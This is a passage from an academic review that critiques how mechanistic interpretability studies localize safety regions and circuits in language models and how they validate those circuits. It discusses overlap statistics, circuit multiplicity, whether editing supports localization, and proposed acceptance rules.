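so two training runs can change the model in exactly the same way with different numbers in A and B.

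The last column of the table, which is more damaging, shows the overlap after Li and colleagues used the same method on ordinary instructions to find a "utility region" and removed it from every safety region. For one SNIP setting, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Removing equal shares of the core and the rest would have left it unchanged. In the example above, a fall to 0.18 would require removing 36 of the 80 core weights and none of the others. The weights on which the datasets agreed were therefore more likely than the rest to matter for ordinary tasks too. This is a failure of discriminant validity, although some overlap between safety and utility regions is natural, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it.

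Wanda's overlap is probably higher partly because of its formula. The size of a weight is the same for every dataset, and all weights that read the same input share a single value for the size of the incoming activations, whereas SNIP's gradient can change separately for each weight. We would therefore expect Wanda's rankings to be more alike than SNIP's, even for unrelated datasets.

The choice of datasets also created some agreement. Nine of the ten came from the same collection and were nearly identical in meaning. Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time in a test of SafeNeuron. When one of these nine came last, it lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, so the regions appeared to have converged. When the original dataset came last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

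SafeLayer has two stages, and only the first gave consistent results. The first stage compares activations for harmful and ordinary questions to find the layers where they begin to diverge. All ten datasets gave a similar pattern, but activations for cooking questions and law questions might diverge in the same layers. The second stage locates the safety layers more exactly by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process?". The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, and Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts with keywords or a GPT-4 judge. With three sets of questions, the refusal counts for Llama 3 peaked at different layers, including 13, 16 and 28.

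Each of these comparisons uses a single method on different datasets, so they don't show whether different methods, such as SNIP and SafeNeuron, find the same weights. Low overlap also doesn't show that the methods are useless in practice, because different weights may be able to perform the same function.

### One task, 7,561 circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit if they chose different but defensible settings. The question matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

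The preregistered grid combined seven ways of scoring connections, seven ways of replacing the activations of removed connections, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four measures of success, three thresholds, two prompt wordings and five random samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One scoring method crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers matter most and how widely the circuit is spread.

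The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The mean overlap was 14%, which Mahale describes as about 45 times the overlap expected by chance. The most common claim, made in 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a widely distributed circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common, made in 28%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit mainly in late layers. Two analyses chosen at random led to different claims 73% of the time.

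Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, as Mahale acknowledges. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 can share at most 0.1% with one of 10,000. Given Mahale's counts for each size, the median overlap would have been only 5% even if every larger circuit had contained every smaller one. The observed median of 4% is therefore very weak evidence about whether the analyses found different mechanisms.

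The comparison with chance has a similar problem. The figure of 45 is the mean overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance between two circuits of 200 connections, the median size. But two random circuits of 10,000 connections would overlap by 18%, since each contains almost a third of the model's 32,491 connections. When calculated from each pair's actual sizes, the chance overlap averages about 2%, so the observed mean is about six times chance.

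Size also helps explain the contradictory claims. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, and the totals imply that it was the one about early layers. The claim about late layers came from small circuits. A circuit of 10 connections might contain only the last steps before the output, while a much larger one might also contain many earlier steps. The two circuits would then be compatible even though the claims based on them contradict each other.

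To correct for this, Mahale dropped size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size. The claims about the main layers then conflicted in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Excluding the very large circuits, whose claims never conflict, raises the 27% to about 45%. So two analysts who both reported a reasonably small circuit would still often disagree about where in the model the behaviour happens.

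Mahale also tested whether different circuits made the same mistakes. The circuits matched in being right or wrong on 60% of prompts, but their accuracy alone would produce nearly all of this agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not interchangeable.

Some of the circuits hardly performed the task, though. The smallest were right about 51% of the time, about what guessing between the two names would give, and two circuits that perform at chance will not make the same mistakes. The selection rule accepted almost every circuit when it measured how much damage removing the circuit caused, but only 22% when it measured how well the circuit worked alone. The low kappa among the most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, is better evidence that circuits really differ.

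The study covers one small model and one task. A larger model has more places where analyses could disagree, but its main mechanism might stand out more clearly. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it by August 2026. The grid gives every combination of settings equal weight, although an experienced analyst would probably avoid some of them. Using the same measure of success throughout, which was the most influential setting, only reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%.

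### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap may mean that a model has several sets of connections that do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their main task, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the opening words again, and has to produce the word that followed them the first time. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. They then extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions with ACDC, an automatic circuit-discovery program.

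| Model | Share of connections kept | Overlap between circuits for the same band | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.01 |

The smallest model has the highest overlap, but its circuits contain almost a third of all connections. Relative to chance, agreement is strongest in the largest model, at about 27 times the expected level.

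Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band. This is weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently, because the connections found for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. In every model above 70M parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules through different components, and their tests detected the difference. The tests would therefore probably have detected a similar difference in the Pythia models, though they could have missed very small effects or differences inside a component.

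Conversely, two methods can agree on many connections while only one of them returns a working circuit. ACDC's circuits overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60 with those from two gradient-based methods, EAP and EAP-IG. At matched circuit sizes in the models above 160M parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC's. EAP-IG scores each connection separately, so it can leave out one that the others need.

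A lenient test can hide such a failure. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the method rejected. In the Pythia experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

These findings are compatible with Mahale's. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the extraction settings fixed, and in the models from 160M upwards, every circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the settings and accepted many circuits that could not do the task alone. Different circuits can be interchangeable under Bayat Makou and colleagues' conditions without being interchangeable under Mahale's.

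### Rival explanations in toy networks

Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit in a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found on average about 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

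They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, and not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". For these two algorithms alone, they found 159 ways of matching the steps to neurons so that every intervention had exactly the predicted effect. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so a perfect score on an intervention test did not show which one the network used.

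If two methods each picked one of the 85 circuits at random, they would pick the same one about 1% of the time. Exact agreement would therefore show that the choices were not random, but the cause could just be a bias that both methods share.

Some of the rival explanations may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, so their number is less worrying than it seems. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of these rivals are equivalent for someone who only wants to know which algorithm a network uses.

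It is hard to tell what the results imply for language models. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so the first trend suggests they would have more interpretations and the second suggests fewer. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that part was still small, with only three neurons per hidden layer.

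### Finding a location and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best at the layers where causal tracing suggests the model stores it. In causal tracing, a researcher adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of the correct answer recovers, the more information about the fact those layers are supposed to hold.

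Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They then used ROME, a method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

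The last comparison makes tracing look worse than it should. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The high success rate also means that a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the model stores the fact there, since the edit would probably have worked at almost any other layer.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed how a probe and an edit can seem to confirm each other. The paper repeated an experiment that used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a Llama-based model, then steered those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. Steering the selected heads worked much better than steering random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). However, the steering vectors were differences in means computed from the same activations used to train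 the probes, so heads where the probes did badly may simply have had noisy steering vectors.

To remove this connection, they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random heads then often worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of the attention layers. Of 24 heads tested one at a time, five were as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The original agreement between probing and editing had depended on a weak edit.

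This is strong evidence against inferring a location from a successful edit, but the edits were less local than they sound. They changed the activation by

(a·o) W b

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W is the layer's output matrix, and a and b are learned. Wang and Veitch restricted b to the selected heads but let a read from every head in the layer. An edit that wrote through one head could therefore use information from 31 others. Repeating the test with a fixed strength in place of a·o would show how much this mattered. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have had some connection with truthfulness that the written answers did not reveal.

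### Rules for accepting a circuit

Disagreements about circuits can be hard to resolve when studies use different tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and shared guidelines, but warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist.

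Some researchers use explicit tests for circuits. *MechRL* (2026) requires that a circuit contain the components people found in earlier analysis, that removing it destroy the behaviour, and that a random circuit of the same size fail to reproduce it. Matching the earlier analysis is weaker confirmation if that analysis used the same kind of patching. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a stricter random comparison, matched for layer and type of component. It also requires evidence that the measurement is sensitive enough, since a circuit may do no better than random components either because the behaviour is spread across many components or because the test is too noisy.

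Well-known circuits do not always pass such tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied its criteria to six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model by hand behaved as expected, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposed formal axioms instead and applied them to one earlier study and to a transformer trained on a logic problem.

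Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes accepting a circuit only if its effects are also stable across languages. Suppose a circuit is said to control whether a model uses masculine, feminine or inclusive forms when it translates into French. The rule has three requirements:

- Necessity: removing the circuit weakens the behaviour by at least a set amount.
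- Sufficiency: copying the circuit's activations from a sentence with a different gender requirement changes the translation as predicted.
- Stability: copying them from a sentence with the same meaning in German or Spanish changes little, and so does altering a circuit that only tracks the language.

The score is the proportion of sampled interventions that have the expected result, and it must exceed a threshold overall and for each language. Researchers set the threshold by running the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a level that few of these circuits reach.

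Long allows the circuit to differ between languages if its effects are stable. But copying activations between languages may require a learned map from one circuit to the other, and a flexible map could produce some of the effects attributed to the circuits.

Averaging the tests is a more serious weakness. If a quarter of the interventions test for surface cues such as language, a circuit could fail all of them, pass everything else and score 0.75, so a rule with a threshold of 0.7 would accept it. Requiring a minimum score on each kind of test would prevent this. Long also acknowledges that several circuits could pass if the model has redundant mechanisms, so the rule cannot show that a circuit is unique. The 2025 paper sets out models, datasets and competing tests for a trial, but it reports no results.

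Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if at least 80% of the defensible analyses support it, or 90% or 95% under stricter versions of the rule. Mahale tested six wordings of the claims about GPT-2 small, and none passed. The vaguest came closest, with 73%. The rule favours vague claims, because a statement true of almost any circuit would pass easily. It would be more useful if it also required the claim to hold much less often for random circuits of the same size.

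*Certified Circuits* (2026) runs a discovery program on random subsets of the data and uses the results to give provable guarantees of stability. Such guarantees can rule out circuits that depend on a few unusual examples. But random subsets of one dataset share its biases, just as the nine similar datasets of harmful requests shared theirs, so researchers would still need to repeat the analysis on data from another source.
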